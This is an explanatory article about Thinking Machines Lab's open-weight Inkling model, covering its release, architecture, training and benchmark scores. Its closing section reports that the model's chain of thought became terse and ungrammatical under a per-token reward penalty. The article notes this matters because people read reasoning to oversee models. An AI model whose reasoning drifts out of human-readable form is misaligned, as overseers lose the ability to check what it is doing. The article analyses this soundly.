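# Inkling, the first open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab

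## The lab, the release and the terms needed to follow it

Inkling is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text. Thinking Machines Lab, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released it on July 15, 2026. Inkling also accepts images and sound, and it answers in text, including computer code. It is the company's first open-weight model, which means anyone may download its weights, run them on their own machines and alter them. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded and runs the company.

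With 975 billion weights, Inkling is among the largest models the public can download. Thinking Machines Lab offered it as a starting point for companies and researchers who want to train a model further for their own purposes, and did not present it as the best model.

### What came out on July 15, 2026

Thinking Machines Lab put two versions of the weights on Hugging Face, a website where AI developers share models. The original, in a format called BF16, stores each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the 975 billion weights fill about 1.95 terabytes. The company's technical summary, *Inkling Model Card* (2026), therefore gives a minimum of 2 terabytes of graphics-chip memory, which eight of Nvidia's B300 data-center chips supply. The other version, NVFP4, stores the weights less precisely, at about four bits each, and needs 600 gigabytes, or four B300s.

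Both versions carry the Apache 2.0 license, a standard software license that, as IBM summarized it, lets developers download, run and fine-tune the model. From release day, people without the hardware to run Inkling could use it online through the lab's own paid service, Tinker, or through the partner companies Together AI, Fireworks, Modal, Databricks and Baseten, which host it.

The lab also previewed a smaller model, Inkling-Small, with 276 billion weights, which it released on July 31 after it had finished testing them. Another model, Inkling 2 Mini, followed in November.

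Thinking Machines Lab conceded in its announcement, *Inkling* (2026), that the model was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". It gave customization as its reason for releasing the model anyway. The lab described its mission as building AI "that extends human will and judgment", and it published the full weights "so that people can make it their own". The lab considered Inkling a good base for customization because of three qualities together: it handles images and sound, it reasons using few words, and customers can train it further on Tinker.

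Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* described the release as a bet that businesses care less about having the smartest general-purpose model than about having one they can make their own. If that is right, the concession does the lab little commercial harm, because a customer's further training closes the gap on the tasks that customer cares about. Thinking Machines Lab made this argument itself, citing the experience of its Tinker customers. If the bet is wrong, customers would do better to start from a stronger model.

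Axios noted that the lab may keep later models closed. It also pointed out that Murati was at OpenAI in 2019, when the company withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse.

### Thinking Machines Lab before Inkling

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and presented her company on February 18, 2025. It then had 29 employees, at least seven of them from OpenAI and others from Meta, Google DeepMind, Character AI and Mistral (Goldman, 2025, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*). John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who had spent the previous five months at its competitor Anthropic, became chief scientist. Barret Zoph, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, became chief technology officer. The founding team also included Lilian Weng, another former OpenAI vice president, and the researcher Luke Metz. The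 company wanted to make AI systems "more widely understood, customizable, and generally capable", and complained that knowledge of how to train them was concentrated in a few top laboratories. Customization was therefore part of the plan from the start, not an excuse devised in 2026 for a middling model.

Investors put about $2 billion into the company in July 2025, before it had a product. Its first product, Tinker, came out in October 2025 as a restricted trial. At launch, Tinker offered only other organizations' open-weight models, which researchers and developers could train further on their own data while the lab ran the machines.

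Several founders left before Inkling was released. Andrew Tulloch, a cofounder, went to Meta late in 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, who was also on the founding team. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) reported Murati's statement that the company had parted ways with Zoph and that Soumith Chintala would take over as chief technology officer. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, reported that at least two more researchers were leaving that week. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the lab's staff told them that the departures had more to do with money than with anything else, though some employees had also been frustrated by the lack of a clear product direction. This account comes from one unnamed person, but it fits the state of the business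 at the time, when Tinker was the only product and the lab had given no hint of when it would have a widely available model.

In May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* previewed a model of the lab's own for live conversation by voice and video, though few people could use it. Most chatbots wait for the user to finish before replying, and take in nothing while they reply. The lab's model repeatedly takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text and produces 200 milliseconds of output, so it can interrupt, translate while someone is still talking, or count push-ups aloud.

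Responding this fast leaves no time for long reasoning, so the lab split the work between two models. A fast "interaction model" talks with the user. When the user asks for something that needs longer reasoning or a web search, it passes the whole conversation to a slower background model, keeps talking, and works the results in as they arrive. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on May 11 that only selected partners would get the system during the preview.

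Thinking Machines Lab wrote that a major goal of Inkling's design was to fill the second role, as the background reasoning model in this system. In that role, it has to pick up a spoken conversation halfway through, so it needs to process sound and pictures directly. The lab had already described its interaction model as trained fully from scratch in the May preview, so Wheatley (2026), in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*, was mistaken in calling Inkling the lab's first such model. Inkling is the first available to the general public.

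### How such a model works

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are often whole short words and otherwise pieces of longer ones. For example, "unhappiness" might become "un", "happi" and "ness". Inkling treats other media in a similar way. It takes an image as patches of 40 by 40 pixels, so a 400 by 400 pixel image yields 100 patches. It takes sound in chunks of a tenth of a second, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026). The model can take up to 1 million tokens into account at once.

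How Inkling processes the tokens depends on its parameters. A formula that estimates an apartment's price as a fixed sum plus an amount per square meter has two parameters, and someone can adjust both until the estimates match real sales. Inkling has 975 billion parameters. In a neural network, the kind of model that all current chatbots use, the parameters are mostly weights, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes. In discussions of AI models, people use "parameters" and "weights" almost interchangeably.

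Inkling is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router, which scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the six with the highest scores. Two more experts process every token. In the sentence "The cat sat", "cat" may go through a different set of six than "sat". The model uses about 41 billion parameters for each token, or about 4 percent of the total, and these are called the active parameters.

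Inkling uses 41 billion parameters for each token, but the selection changes from token to token, so over a long answer the model will use far more of its experts. All 975 billion parameters therefore have to stay in memory. The design saves computation, and with it time and money, but not storage. Press reports blurred the per-token figure. Wheatley wrote that Inkling draws on 41 billion parameters for the average prompt, and Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, that it does so for any given task.

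Training sets the model's parameters in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in its training data. Given "The Eiffel Tower stands in", it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the parameters to make "Paris" slightly more probable. The lab pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video.

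After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with three more, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Post-training teaches it to answer. One method is to train it on many questions paired with good replies, so that it learns to produce the replies. Thinking Machines Lab began Inkling's post-training this way, using examples generated by other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Axios reported that this data was used in the "final training phase", which describes post-training as a whole. The lab said more specifically that it used the examples to start post-training, and that this step took a small fraction of post-training's computing power.

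Most of the rest went into reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts instead of copying example answers. Suppose the task is to multiply 17 by 23. The model tries many times, and a program gives each attempt, or rollout, one point if its final answer is 391 and zero otherwise. Training then makes whatever the model did in the successful attempts more likely. This requires a reliable way to score attempts, which is much harder to provide for an essay or a piece of advice than for arithmetic.

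Before it answers, a model of this type writes out intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought. To multiply 17 by 23, it might write "17 times 20 is 340, 17 times 3 is 51, together 391." Longer chains tend to give better answers on hard problems, but they cost more because the user pays for every token. Inkling has a setting called thinking effort that controls how much reasoning it writes. The lab ran its published benchmarks at 0.99, close to the maximum.

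Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually by someone other than its maker, to improve its performance on a particular task. In the lab's own demonstration, an employee asked Inkling to fine-tune itself so that it would never use the letter "e", a rule that, according to Thinking Machines Lab, instructions alone cannot reliably enforce. Inkling wrote a scoring rule (ten points for an answer without the letter, zero for any other), generated practice data, and started a training job on Tinker, which finished after about 27 minutes. Asked what to do when a team finally releases a large language model, the altered model gave an answer without an "e", which included the advice to "party, thank staff, post a summary". The example shows the whole procedure working, but with a goal that was unusually easy to score, since a computer can check for a letter instantly and a law firm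 that wants better contracts has no such test.

### Open weights are not open source

All of this further training is possible because the lab published the weights. Under the stricter definition, an open-source model also comes with its training data and training code, so that outsiders can inspect what it learned from and, with enough computing power, rebuild it. An open-weight model may come with neither. People who have only the weights can use and modify the model, but they cannot work out exactly what data it was trained on.

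Inkling is open-weight, so a user can change how it behaves. Thinking Machines Lab disclosed only that the training data came from publicly available sources, third parties, or synthetic generation. Another company statement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted, mentions the open internet and public data repositories but names no dataset. A user therefore cannot check whether a given book or website was in the training data, or repeat the training without it. News reports often call models like this "open source" despite these limits.

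Developers of closed models release even less. The leading products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run only on computers that those companies or their partners control, and customers use them by sending requests and receiving answers.

### The models Inkling competes with

The comparisons that matter most for Inkling are with other open-weight models, since a company looking for a model to fine-tune can choose any of them. Most of the strong ones are Chinese. They include Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and its successor K2.6, and DeepSeek's V4, which Thinking Machines tested in its "Pro" version. The main American competitor is Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the chipmaker Nvidia. Inkling's download page on Hugging Face compares it with all of these and with three closed American models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

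Thinking Machines Lab also benefits from some of its rivals. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 generated part of Inkling's early post-training data. The lab acknowledged that the arrangement of Inkling's experts largely follows DeepSeek-V3, an earlier DeepSeek model. Nvidia made the chips on which the lab trained Inkling and is also an investor in the lab. By August 2026, customers of the lab's Tinker service could fine-tune Kimi K2.6, Nemotron models and a newer GLM model as well as Inkling, so the lab can earn money even when a customer chooses a rival's model.

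## The lab's account of the architecture and multimodal pretraining

Inkling is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers that each adjust it. Thinking Machines Lab described its variant in a few short paragraphs of the release announcement. Much of the detail comes from the configuration file released with the weights, and from engineers who adapted two open-source programs for running models, SGLang and vLLM. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Inkling, a Frontier Multimodal Model* (2026), a collaboration with the lab's engineers, gives the formulas. vLLM (2026) gives layer counts and some accuracy tests.

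### One token's path through the network

Inkling converts each token into a list of 6,144 numbers by looking it up in a table with a row for each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in its vocabulary. If "bank" is a single token, its row is the same in "The river burst its bank" as in a sentence about money, so the layers have to distinguish the two meanings.

Each of the 66 layers works in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so an earlier "river" can affect how the model represents "bank". A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Each step produces 6,144 numbers, and the model adds each one to the matching number in the token's list. After the last layer, the model compares the final list with every entry in its vocabulary to calculate the probabilities for the next token.

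Running all 66 layers for every new token is slow, so the lab added eight small layers that predict the next eight tokens. The full network then checks the predictions in a single pass and keeps those it accepts. In vLLM's measurements, a pass yielded 4.5 tokens on average, and single-user speed rose from 140 to 380 tokens per second.

### The router and the experts

The feed-forward step is one ordinary network in the first two layers and the mixture of experts in the other 64. Each expert is an eighth as wide as the ordinary network, and eight experts process each token, so the total width used for each token is the same in every layer.

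The router calculates a raw score for every expert, including the two shared experts, which process every token. It then applies the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which converts each raw score to a number between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, and 2 becomes 0.88. Many earlier routers used softmax, which makes all the scores add up to 1, so one expert's score can rise only if others fall. With the sigmoid, several experts can score close to 1 for the same token.

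Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens gets more training, improves, and so receives still more, while others sit idle on expensive chips. A common remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but the penalty competes with the goal of predicting the next token well. Inkling instead uses a method from DeepSeek-V3. The training program keeps a small adjustment, or bias, for each expert, lowering it when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused.

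Suppose two experts are candidates for the sixth place, one with a score of 0.70 and the other with 0.68. If the first is overloaded and has a bias of −0.03, its adjusted score is 0.67 and the second gets the token. The bias affects only the selection, and the model still weights the experts' outputs by their original scores.

The lab departs from the usual design in how it sets those weights. Most models with shared experts, according to LMSYS, add the shared experts' output on top of the rest, independently of the router. Inkling instead puts the six selected experts and the two shared ones into one calculation:

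weight of expert i = c × sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₈)

Here s₁ to s₈ are the eight sigmoid scores and c is a scaling factor. If the six selected experts' scores add up to 4.0 and the shared experts score 0.6 and 0.4, the shared experts receive a fifth of the total weight. If none of the 256 experts suits a token well, the six scores might add up to only 1.0, and the shared experts would get half. vLLM calls the shared experts "expert sinks" because they can absorb weight in this way. The lab has published no comparison between this arrangement and the usual one.

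Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who examined the configuration, compared Inkling with two Chinese rivals. Inkling uses about 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token (4.2 percent), GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion of 744 billion (5.4 percent), and Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of about 1 trillion (3.2 percent). Inkling therefore needs about as much computation per token as GLM-5.2, but has 231 billion more parameters to store.

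Nearly all of the model's parameters are in its experts, according to the published dimensions. Each expert consists of three tables of 6,144 by 3,072 numbers, or about 57 million parameters. With 258 experts in each of 64 layers, the total is roughly 935 billion. The eight active experts in each of those layers account for 29 billion active parameters. Most of the other 12 billion or so active parameters are in attention, the first two layers and the vocabulary tables.

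### Attention and the memory for a million tokens

In each layer, attention computes three shorter lists for every token, called the query, the key and the value. To update "bank", the model compares the query for "bank" with the keys of "bank" and the tokens before it. The better a token's key matches, the more its value contributes to the update. Each layer of Inkling runs 64 of these comparisons, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries.

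The model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory so that it does not have to recompute them for every new token. The memory this takes grows with the length of the text and becomes a serious problem at a million tokens.

Inkling limits the computation attention requires by restricting most layers to recent text. According to the configuration on Hugging Face, a token can attend only to the latest 512 tokens in 55 of the 66 layers. This is called sliding-window attention because the window moves along with the text. Every sixth layer is global and covers the whole context. Information can still travel further than 512 tokens through the local layers, because each one passes on information from the layer below. Five local layers in a row can carry it about 2,500 tokens, and the next global layer can access it from anywhere in the context.

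The configuration allows an estimate of the memory saving. In a global layer, groups of eight heads share keys and values, so the model stores eight sets of each. Each key and value has 128 numbers, so a global layer stores 2,048 numbers per token, or 4,096 bytes in 16-bit format. At the exact maximum of 1,048,576 tokens, the 11 global layers together need about 47 gigabytes. The 55 local layers together need only about 0.2 gigabytes because they never keep more than 512 tokens.

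If all 66 layers were global, the memory would come to about 283 gigabytes, so the mixed design saves about five-sixths. If the existing local layers kept the full context instead, the total would be higher, at about 520 gigabytes, because each of them stores 16 sets of keys and values. These figures are for one conversation, and a server handling several long ones needs the memory for each.

### Learned positions and short convolutions

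A transformer's comparison of queries with keys doesn't account for how far apart two words are, so the model needs another way to represent position. Most current models use rotary position embeddings, or RoPE, which rotate every query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that the comparison between two tokens reflects the distance between them. MIT EECS's *A new way to increase the capabilities of large language models* describes this as a fixed rotation based on relative distance. Two tokens ten places apart get the same relative rotation, whatever the words are.

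Inkling learns the effect of distance instead. In each head, a token produces a fourth list, r, of 16 numbers besides its query, key and value. A learned table P turns this list into a bonus or penalty for each distance. The score for how much token i attends to an earlier token j is

score(i, j) = α (qᵢ · kⱼ) + rᵢ · P(i − j)

where q and k are the query and key, and α is a fixed scale. Since r depends on the token, different words can have different preferences. A word such as "its" might favor tokens a few places back, where its noun is likely to be, while a rare name might give distance little weight.

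The second term applies only to distances below 1,024 tokens, a limit that Raschka noted is easy to miss if one reads only the lab's announcement. This range covers the whole window of the local layers. In the global layers, a token 2,000 places back and one 900,000 places back both get a distance term of zero, so the model has to find them by their content. The global layers also scale up their attention scores as the context grows, apparently from 128,000 tokens on. This probably counteracts attention's tendency to spread too thinly over many tokens.

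Thinking Machines Lab wrote that relative positions perform better than RoPE and extrapolate better to longer sequences. The claim is plausible because RoPE produces unfamiliar rotations when a text is longer than those the model trained on, whereas Inkling's distance term takes no new values after 1,024 tokens. But the lab published no numbers, and settling the question would require an ablation, which trains two otherwise identical models with and without the feature.

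The best available evidence on how Inkling handles long texts comes from a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the model has to retrieve a piece of information hidden in a long text. The vLLM team ran the test on the compressed version of Inkling, using both its own software and a reference implementation to check that the two agreed.

| Length of text in tokens | vLLM | Reference |
|---|---|---|
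| 2,000 to 221,000 | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 294,000 to 513,000 | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| 586,000 to 805,000 | 81.4% | 84.1% |
| 878,000 | 70.9% | 80.9% |

The last row is based on 110 trials and the others on 440 each, and the team warned that results above 800,000 tokens varied from run to run. Even so, retrieval clearly gets worse in the second half of the advertised window, on a task much easier than reasoning about a long document. The lab's Tinker service offers Inkling with at most 256,000 tokens of context, a length at which the model made few errors in the test. The test included no RoPE model, so it provides no comparison with RoPE. The lab has also not disclosed the length of the training texts, so outsiders cannot tell at what length extrapolation begins.

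Another unusual feature is the short convolution, a small operation that mixes each token with the three before it. For each number x in a token's list, it calculates

yₜ = xₜ + w₀xₜ + w₁xₜ₋₁ + w₂xₜ₋₂ + w₃xₜ₋₃

where t is the token's position and the four weights w are learned separately for each place in the list. In "New York", the representation of "York" can take in "New" this way without any help from attention. Every layer does this four times: to the keys, to the values, to the output of attention and to the output of the feed-forward step. Hugging Face explained the idea as relieving attention and the experts of purely local work.

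Together, these convolutions have only about 4 million parameters, calculated from the configuration, but they complicate the software. LMSYS had to write special code to combine them with other operations, which raised overall speed by 5 to 8 percent. The learned positions also needed special code, so vLLM could not run Inkling on AMD's chips at launch.

It is unknown whether the convolutions improve the model. Raschka pointed out that the lab had released no ablation for them, for the relative positions, or for an extra step that rescales each token's list of numbers before the first layer. Without one, he wrote, it is unclear whether these choices mainly help quality, long texts, stable training or speed. Developers have Inkling's complete design to copy, but no measurements of what each part contributes.

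### How sound and images enter

Many models that handle images or sound use a separate encoder, a sizable network that processes the picture or recording before the language model receives it. Inkling has only a light conversion step for each medium, and the rest of the processing happens in the model's 66 layers. The lab calls this design "encoder-free". The term is a little loose because the lab's model card mentions a "hierarchical patch encoder" for images, though that encoder has only four layers.

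Inkling uses a format called dMel for sound. Thinking Machines Lab cites a 2024 paper by Richard He Bai and colleagues for the format, though Raschka credited it to the lab. The conversion measures the energy in 80 frequency bands for each tenth of a second of sound. The bands are narrower at low pitches, roughly as in human hearing. A chart of these measurements over time is called a mel spectrogram. The software then rounds each measurement to one of 16 levels, so a tenth of a second becomes 80 whole numbers.

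The model has learned a list of 6,144 numbers for every combination of band and level. It adds up the 80 lists that apply, and the sum has the same form as the list for a word. A ten-second question becomes 100 such lists. The format keeps 3,200 bits per second, compared with 256,000 in an ordinary 16-bit recording at the 16 kilohertz that Inkling expects. The lab recommends recordings of at most 20 minutes. That is 12,000 tokens, about 1 percent of the context window, so the limit must have another cause, perhaps the length of the recordings used in training.

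An image patch of 40 by 40 pixels in three colors contains 4,800 numbers. The four-layer network merges neighboring pixels into small blocks, then merges those into larger ones, until one list of 6,144 numbers represents the whole patch. Images can measure up to about 4,096 pixels on each side, which gives more than 10,000 patches. In its evaluations, the lab enlarged smaller images up to double their original width and height. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels became 2,500 patches instead of 625, which makes fine print easier to read but uses four times as many tokens.

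Text, sound and image tokens then form a single sequence. When a user asks aloud about a bar chart, attention can connect the tokens of the spoken question directly to the image patches that show the relevant bar.

Inkling's support for video is less clear. The lab lists video in the training data, and the image network can process two frames at a time. The Hugging Face version of the model card describes how the model encodes "images and video", but both versions of the card list only text, images and audio as inputs. No video scores have been published, and Hugging Face said it had not evaluated how well Inkling handles video as released, though it expected the capability to be useful to people who fine-tune the model.

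Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes a model that still takes both sound and images, but the lab changed the design in its second generation, which began in November. According to PyTorchKR's *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026), Inkling 2 Small has no audio input and uses a vision encoder with 292 million parameters instead of the encoder-free approach. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) likewise lists only images and text as inputs for Inkling 2 Mini.

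The return to an encoder suggests that the lab found the lighter approach inadequate for images, though it may have had other priorities for a model aimed at coding and office work. Dropping sound is the bigger change, because the lab had designed Inkling to work behind a voice assistant.

### Audio and vision scores

The lab compared Inkling with "omni" models, which handle text, sound and images, and with two Kimi models that accept images but have no audio scores. All the figures in the table come from the lab. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni-Plus are closed; the others are open-weight.

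| Model | Audio MC | MMAU | VoiceBench | MMMU Pro | CharXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 56.6% | 77.2% | 91.4% | 73.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 24.3% | 77.5% | 88.8% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 23.2% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 53.0% | 63.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | – | – | – | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | – | – | 79.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5 Omni-Plus | 37.6% | 81.1% | 92.4% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
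| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8% | 82.5% | 94.3% | 82.0% | 80.2% |

Audio MC tests spoken conversations over several turns, in which the model has to remember and apply what the user said earlier. Inkling scored more than twice as high as the two open omni models. The three have nearly the same scores on MMAU, which consists of questions about speech, music and other sounds. Inkling has a small lead on VoiceBench, where the questions are spoken.

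This pattern is consistent with a model that perceives audio about as well as its open rivals but reasons about it much better. It is also consistent with the difference in size, since Qwen3-Omni has about 30 billion parameters, a thirtieth of Inkling's total, and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni is also far smaller. The table therefore shows that Inkling was among the best open-weight models for sound in July 2026, but it cannot show that the encoder-free design is the reason.

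Inkling was generally weaker than the two Kimi models on images. Both beat it on MMMU Pro, a set of college-level questions with pictures. On CharXiv, which asks about charts from scientific papers, Inkling scored slightly higher than K2.5 but lower than K2.6. When the models could run Python code, for example to zoom in on part of a chart, Inkling's score rose to 82.0 percent and K2.6's to 86.7 percent.

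Some of the comparisons are less precise than their decimal places suggest. The lab itself ran the other models on Audio MC because the official leaderboard did not include them. VoiceBench grades answers by matching exact text, so the lab added an instruction telling models which format to use. On MMMU Pro, vLLM measured about 70 percent for the compressed version of Inkling, about three points below the lab's figure, although the settings may have differed. A difference that large would change Inkling's rank against Qwen3.5 Omni-Plus.

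Hugging Face also tried the model informally on six recordings and five photographed exam and document questions. Inkling usually transcribed the speech or text before reasoning about the question. Its answers took between 105 and 778 tokens for recordings and from 1,100 to several thousand for images. More reasoning improved the logic of the answers but not the model's recognition of the audio. The samples are too small to measure accuracy.

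### Pretraining

Inkling was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens, about three times the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported for V3. The two numbers are not fully comparable because Inkling's total includes image patches and slices of sound, and the lab has not said what share was text.

During training, an algorithm called an optimizer sets how far to move each parameter after every batch of data. The lab used two optimizers, Muon for the large tables of weights and Adam for everything else. Adam, the standard choice for many years, keeps a running record for each parameter and adapts the size of its steps accordingly. Muon, a newer method, treats a whole table as a unit. The raw corrections to a table tend to be strong in a few directions and weak in the rest, and Muon evens them out so that the weaker ones also influence the model.

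It also changed weight decay, a routine that shrinks all weights slightly at each step to keep them from growing without limit. Each update has a size set by the learning rate, η. If the updates point in more or less random directions, they add about η² to the squared length of the weights at every step. If decay removes a fraction k of the weights per step, it reduces the squared length by about 2k times its current value. The two effects balance when

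length² = η² / 2k

Normally the decay k is proportional to the learning rate η, so the balanced length depends on η and the weights shrink as η falls toward the end of training. The lab made k proportional to η² instead, so η cancels out and the length settles at a constant. It reported that this kept the overall size of the weights stable across training runs of different durations, which should make it easier to tune settings on a short run and reuse them on a long one. It showed no curves and did not report whether the resulting model was better.

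The lab trained Inkling on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack that links 72 graphics chips so closely that they can work almost as one machine. It has not disclosed how many racks it used or for how long. It called Inkling its "first major training effort".

The amount of computation can still be estimated. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter and token: two to make the prediction, and four to work out how each parameter should change. For Inkling this gives

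6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

This is an estimate, and the lab has published no figure. It leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, all post-training, and any failed or experimental runs, so the true total is probably higher. The same formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, less than a third as much. The estimate is just above 10²⁵, a threshold in European Union law. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, a plausible rate for this generation, the run would occupy about 4,300 chips, or 60 racks, for a month.

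The lab soon found ways to get more from its computing power. Inkling-Small came close to Inkling on many tests with 12 billion active parameters instead of 41 billion, and the lab credited these results to better pretraining data and an improved recipe. In November, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) again listed more efficient pretraining among the reasons for that model's gains.

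## Reinforcement learning, thinking effort and the shortening of Inkling's reasoning

After pretraining Inkling to continue text, Thinking Machines Lab taught it to solve problems, use tools and stop reasoning at a sensible point, mostly through reinforcement learning. As this training went on, Inkling's chain of thought became terser and less grammatical. Shorter reasoning saves customers money, but the change also matters for safety because people read a model's chain of thought to check what it is doing.

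### The supervised start and the 30 million rollouts

Thinking Machines Lab post-trained Inkling on math, coding and other tool use, audio, images, chat and safety. It began with supervised fine-tuning, which trained Inkling to copy answers written by Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models. The lab called this step a bootstrap. Reinforcement learning needs one because it can only reinforce successes that occur. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts, almost every batch of attempts contains nothing to learn from, but training can start if copying worked solutions first raises the rate to one in ten.

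Training on existing examples takes less computing power than reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate every attempt token by token, so the bootstrap's small share of the total doesn't show how much the teacher models influenced Inkling. The borrowed examples probably set the style in which Inkling first wrote out its reasoning, and later training changed that style. The lab has not disclosed how many examples it used, what they covered or which models besides Kimi wrote them, so commentators who interpret the use of a Chinese model politically have little information to work from.

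For reinforcement learning, the lab used what it called synthetic and human-created environments. An environment is a task together with a way to score the result, such as a program with a bug and a set of tests that a correct repair must pass. Some rewards were for factual accuracy and well-judged confidence instead of completed tasks. In the coding and tool-use tasks, the lab ran Inkling inside many harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools) and randomly changed which tools were available and how the model had to call them. Otherwise, a model can come to depend on the exact names and formats of its training tools, which will differ from those of a customer's tools.

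The training was asynchronous, meaning that some chips generated new attempts (rollouts) while others updated the model. Rollouts range from a few hundred tokens to many thousands, so waiting for a whole batch to finish would leave chips idle. However, a long rollout may come from a slightly older version of the model than the one it updates, which can make training unstable. Thinking Machines Lab reported that training stayed stable over two long runs totaling more than 30 million rollouts.

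The lab tracked progress with a combined score on reasoning tests that it had kept out of the training, including AIME (a mathematics competition), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard expert questions). The score rose log-linearly, which means that multiplying the amount of training by the same factor added about the same number of points each time. For example, a model that gained 4 points between 300,000 and 3 million rollouts would need to reach 30 million to gain another 4.

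The steady rise suggests that Thinking Machines Lab stopped reinforcement learning while it was still improving the model. In November, the lab listed "a large, unified RL run" among the reasons Inkling 2 Small was so much stronger.

### How Inkling learned to adjust its effort

Inkling learned to adjust its thinking effort during the same training. From one attempt to the next, the lab varied the level of effort specified in the system message, the text that precedes a conversation and tells the model how to behave. It also varied the amount of reward it deducted for each token.

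The lab has not published its reward formula, in the announcement or in the model card. A simple version shows how the method could work:

reward = success − cost × tokens

Suppose Inkling solves a certain kind of problem 80 percent of the time when it writes 8,000 tokens, and 74 percent of the time when it writes 2,000. The table gives the average reward for each length at three invented penalties per token.

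| Cost per token | 8,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 0.784 | 0.736 |
| 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.00003 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

With a penalty of 0.00001 per token, the long and short answers earn the same average reward, because the extra 6,000 tokens subtract 0.06 and raise the success rate by 0.06. The long answer earns more if the penalty is lower, and the short answer earns more if it is higher. The model's input includes the system message but not the penalty. If a message asking for low effort always comes with a high penalty, training makes short reasoning more likely after that message.

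Under the same formula, a model can learn to use very different amounts of reasoning at one setting. On an easy question, the success rate may be 99 percent after 200 tokens and no higher after 5,000, so even a small penalty per token favors stopping early. On a hard question, thousands more tokens may raise the success rate enough to outweigh the penalty. Because the setting relies on a learned tendency, it doesn't guarantee a short answer as a fixed token limit would.

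Developers who use Inkling through Tinker can set the effort for each request and see the chain of thought before the answer. Thinking Machines Lab published curves of performance against tokens for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line, for HLE, and for IFBench, which tests following instructions. The lab reported that Inkling needed a third as many tokens as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra to reach the same score on Terminal-Bench. Such curves are more useful to buyers than a single score at maximum effort, since buyers pay for every token. They still don't show the full cost, because one model's tokens may take more computation or have a higher price than another's.

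### Why the chain of thought lost its grammar

Thinking Machines Lab reported that Inkling's reasoning grew more concise during reinforcement learning. The lab said the model dropped "grammatical overhead", but the reasoning remained comprehensible and the style of the final answers to users did not change. It called the shift emergent, writing that the reward had not targeted it and that "efficiency alone drove the compression". This observation led to headlines that Inkling had shortened its own reasoning.

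Inkling's reward during reinforcement learning included a penalty for every token, even "the", so the model could raise its reward by leaving out words it didn't need. For example, if a fifth of a 5,000-token chain of thought consists of words and phrases such as "the", "so we can" and "let me now", leaving them out saves 1,000 tokens. At a penalty of 0.00001 per token, that adds 0.01 to the reward, provided the model reasons just as well without them. As far as the lab has disclosed, no part of the reward measured grammar, and nobody told the model to leave out articles.

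A reward difference of a hundredth of a point can determine what the model learns. Many current methods compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce the ones that did better than the rest. When all the attempts are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, so the shortest attempt is always favored. Over 30 million rollouts, such a small but consistent advantage would be enough to change how a model writes. The lab has not said whether it used one of these comparison methods.

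So the terse style was an unplanned result of a pressure the lab applied deliberately, though "curtailed its own reasoning" suggests something more spontaneous. The lab could test this by repeating part of the training with the token cost set to zero. If the model kept its grammar, the token cost would be the cause; otherwise the cause would have to be something else, such as a limit on the length of attempts. The lab has published no such comparison.

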